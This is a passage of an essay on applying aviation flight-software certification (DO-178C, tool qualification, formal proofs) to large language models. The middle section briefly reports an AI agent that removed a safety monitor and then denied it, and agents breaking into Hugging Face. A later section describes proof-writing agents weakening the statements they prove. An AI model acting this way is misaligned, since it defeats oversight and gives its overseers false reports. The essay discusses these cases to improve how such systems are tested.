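A general-purpose language model also has no bounded operational design domain (ODD), because nobody can list the conditions for everything people might ask a chatbot to do. For the "No Entry" sign detector, engineers could reduce the conditions to 288 combinations. The lack of such a list is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the possible small grey images.

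Developers could instead measure how often the model breaks the Spec in a random sample of last month's conversations with users. That error rate might not hold once people found new uses for the model.

OpenAI has also released a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This is a form of forward tracing, and could reveal statements that have no test. But so few examples can't show that failures are rare. If a model passes five randomly chosen tests of one statement, its failure rate on that statement could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

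An aircraft developer could give the model a narrower job, such as answering the crew's questions about the flight manual. That comes closer to having an operational design domain (ODD), but pilots can still phrase a question in countless ways. If the developer allowed only 200 fixed questions, people could check all the answers, but the aircraft could then store those answers and wouldn't need the model.

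### What survives

| Flight software practice | Applied to a large language model |
|---|---|
| Each requirement has one meaning and a possible test | Works for some rules, fails where the model must use judgement |
| Every requirement has a test | Achievable for the written rules |
| Every part of the program serves a requirement | Fails, because nobody can trace most of the weights |
| Tests cover the conditions of use | Fails without a bounded ODD |
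| Safety engineers review derived requirements | Fails, because nobody records the model's choices |
| Version control | Works for the Spec, the data and the weights |
| Change impact analysis | Works for the Spec, but a retrained model needs all its tests again |
| Incident records | Work, though the cause may remain unknown |

The flight software practices that still apply to language models don't depend on understanding the weights. For example, the Spec has dated versions and a changelog. Mowshowitz compared the October version with the previous one and found that OpenAI had moved a principle about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, which they can. In an aviation project, such a change would prompt an impact analysis, in which engineers list every test and safety argument that relied on the old rule. OpenAI could do the same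 with its tests of the Spec.

Incident records are useful for learned models too. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed a week before the new Spec appeared that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Engineers can save the model version, the instructions and the agent's actions, and use them to build a test that they run on every later model. They may also need to record the server's settings, since differences in rounding can change a model's output. An incident can also lead to a new requirement. One root-level rule in the October Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. An engineer could have written that rule after reading about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

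OpenAI differs most from a flight software project in how it handles known failures. A flight software developer has to fix or justify every known departure from the requirements before approval. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which it usually writes up to three months ahead of them. It also describes problems that more time won't necessarily fix: training can't cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

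### Rules for the instructions

In June 2026, Zietsman argued that aviation's rules suit the documents that instruct a model better than the model itself. One such document is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Reviewers can check it for gaps before anyone uses it, as they do with software requirements. They can ask whether it defines success, how people will check the output, and when the instructions will stop being valid.

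None of the 34 documents that Zietsman examined had an expiry condition. This could matter because a maintenance assistant might keep following instructions based on an old manual after the manufacturer has revised it.

Zietsman's scores are weaker evidence than the argument. They come from PromptQ, a framework that Zietsman designed and promotes, and the raters were language models. Zietsman acknowledges that using the framework to find a gap is circular, and that a complete document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Checking the instructions is worthwhile, but it is like reviewing the requirements for the gear warning without testing the warning.

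### When a tool needs qualification

If a language model stays on the ground and writes code, the aircraft carries only the code. The model is then a development tool, like a compiler or a test program. DO-178C determines which tools need qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify them. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
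|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Developers of a TQL-1 tool have to treat it much like level A flight software, with detailed requirements, traceability and full structural coverage. A large language model can't meet those objectives, for the same reasons it can't be used as flight software. Even a qualified model wouldn't stay qualified for long, because companies often replace their models within months. As Zietsman describes DO-330, a changed tool needs requalification, and if only its operating environment changes, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent.

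A tool needs qualification only if developers rely on its output without fully checking it. EASA restated this for AI tools in 2026, saying that a tool may not need to be qualified if people "fully and independently" verify its output. DO-178C already treats programmers this way, with objectives for what they produce and who checks it but none for how they think. A language model can take the programmer's place as long as the checking stays as strict.

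### A route across Mars

JPL has tried this approach with spacecraft commands, though not with flight software. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude planned. According to JPL, the model analysed photographs and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and chose waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

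The engineers made only minor changes, according to Anthropic. One part of the route went through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Photographs taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that stretch into finer steps. Their review helped because they had better information, and a second look at the orbital photographs might not have led to the same change.

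Two successful drives, with human corrections, are weak evidence of how often such plans would be dangerous. A route is also easier to check than flight software, which has to work for every input it might receive over decades. The route has to work only once, on ground that engineers can simulate.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can cover all those inputs, but writing proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote them. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, on 123 open-source libraries:

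1. Each library already had fuzz tests, which feed it large amounts of generated data and watch for crashes.
2. The team turned each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program: for every input under 64 megabytes, it exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, a language for machine-checkable proofs.
4. Rocq's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, checked it.

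The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, or places where a test calls a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude patched bugs as it worked. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

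The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take more than five years to read at one line a second without a break. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever or whatever wrote it. A flight software project could therefore qualify the proof checker, at TQL-4 or TQL-5, and leave the language model unqualified.

Anthropic contrasts this speed with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the kernel's size as about 8,700 lines of C, which works out at roughly two lines per person per working day. But the comparison exaggerates the gain, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, while most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. A gear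 warning with 5000 typed in place of 500 wouldn't crash, nor would one with the forgotten `bench_mode` line, so a proof of that kind would catch neither error.

OpenNET reports that Claude went further in one part of the project and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published specification. A flight software requirement would need a proof of this kind.

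The no-crash proofs assume that a program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Flight software often runs several tasks at once on other processors, and it has to meet deadlines, which a proof that a program "exits normally" doesn't cover. The restriction to RISC-V may be the easiest of these limits to remove. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), from a security company, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

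Even with these limits, a no-crash proof would be useful evidence under DO-178C. It would help show that the software copes with abnormal inputs, an objective that applies even at level D. It would also serve much of the purpose of a language subset by ruling out memory errors in code that breaks the usual restrictions.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker can't establish whether the statement it has checked is the one that engineers needed. Suppose a language model turns the gear warning's requirement into this formal statement: whenever the warning sounds, the aircraft is below 500 feet, the gear is not down and the flaps are extended. A program that contains only `warn = 0;` satisfies it, because the warning never sounds. The statement must also require the warning to sound whenever all three conditions hold.

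Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way. They work for a company that sells verification, but they draw on other people's studies. In one, a model was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, and it mostly reproduced a textbook version of the method. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real code. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into a formal language. About 90 per cent of its statements compiled, but only about 60 per cent were faithful to the original.

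People make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, reported that a formal specification in one of Cryspen's libraries described a different function from the one in the encryption standard it was meant to represent. The error dated from August 2024. The proof that should have compared the code with the specification was marked as assumed, so the checker never detected the mismatch.

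Errors can also occur in the software a proof relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, written in the language Lean, revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proof didn't cover. Proofs about compiled programs, like Claude's, rely on fewer such layers, but *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking.

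Cheap proofs make DO-333's demand for complete requirements more important, because people will have many more formal statements to review.

### One model writing everything

Suppose developers use a single model to write the gear warning's detailed requirements, code, tests and formal statement. The model misinterprets "not down" as "no leg is down", so the warning stays silent if only the nose leg is stuck. The tests all pass and achieve full MC/DC, the trace links are complete, and the proof is valid, because all four items contain the same error.

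A developer who tests their own code can make this mistake too, but usually in only one project. If many avionics companies used the same model, the misreading could appear in all their products.

One AI agent can review another's work. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from Python's main interpreter into Lean, and a function counted only after a second agent had approved the copy. By November, 4,071 functions had passed. The effort produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory.

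Their stronger safeguard was probably the real Python interpreter. They tested each copy against it on tens of thousands of inputs. A new flight function usually has no reference program like that. If both agents run on the same model, the reviewer may well misread "not down" in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. This arrangement would meet the wording of DO-178C's independence rule, because the reviewer didn't write the code, but it would miss the rule's purpose. Using a different company's model for the reviewer is better, though Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer.

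People therefore have to stay in charge of deciding what the software should do and how to test it. For the gear warning, the work could be divided like this:

1. People write the system requirement and the high-level software requirement. They ask pilots and landing gear engineers what "not down" should mean.
2. The model writes the low-level requirements and the C code, and static analysers reject any code outside the language subset.
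3. Reviewers compare the low-level requirements and the code with the high-level requirement.
4. Testers who haven't seen the model's work write tests from the high-level requirement, including one with only the nose leg stuck.
5. A qualified tool measures coverage, and a person investigates any line that the tests didn't reach.
6. If a property is worth proving, people write the formal statement, the model writes the proof, and a qualified checker checks it.

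This would catch the misreading at step 3 or 4, and `bench_mode` at step 3 or 5. But it would save less labour than you might expect from the model's speed, since people still do most of the work on requirements, reviews and tests. Many level A objectives require independent checking, and generating code faster doesn't speed up that review.

### Functions that can't be written as code

All of this works only if somebody can state what the program should do and ordinary code can do it. The gear warning meets both conditions, as does the monitor that checks a recommended altitude against a table. A language model could make such monitors easier to write and prove correct.

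A language model might also make some neural networks unnecessary. If it could write a faster version of the slow cruising-altitude algorithm that Collins replaced with a network, the result would be an ordinary program, and developers could apply DO-178C to it in full.

The "No Entry" sign detector is different. A language model could write the code that trains and runs the network, and even prove that the loops running it never crash. But the knowledge of what a sign looks like through a wet lens at dusk would still be in the weights, which neither a person nor a language model can yet check line by line.
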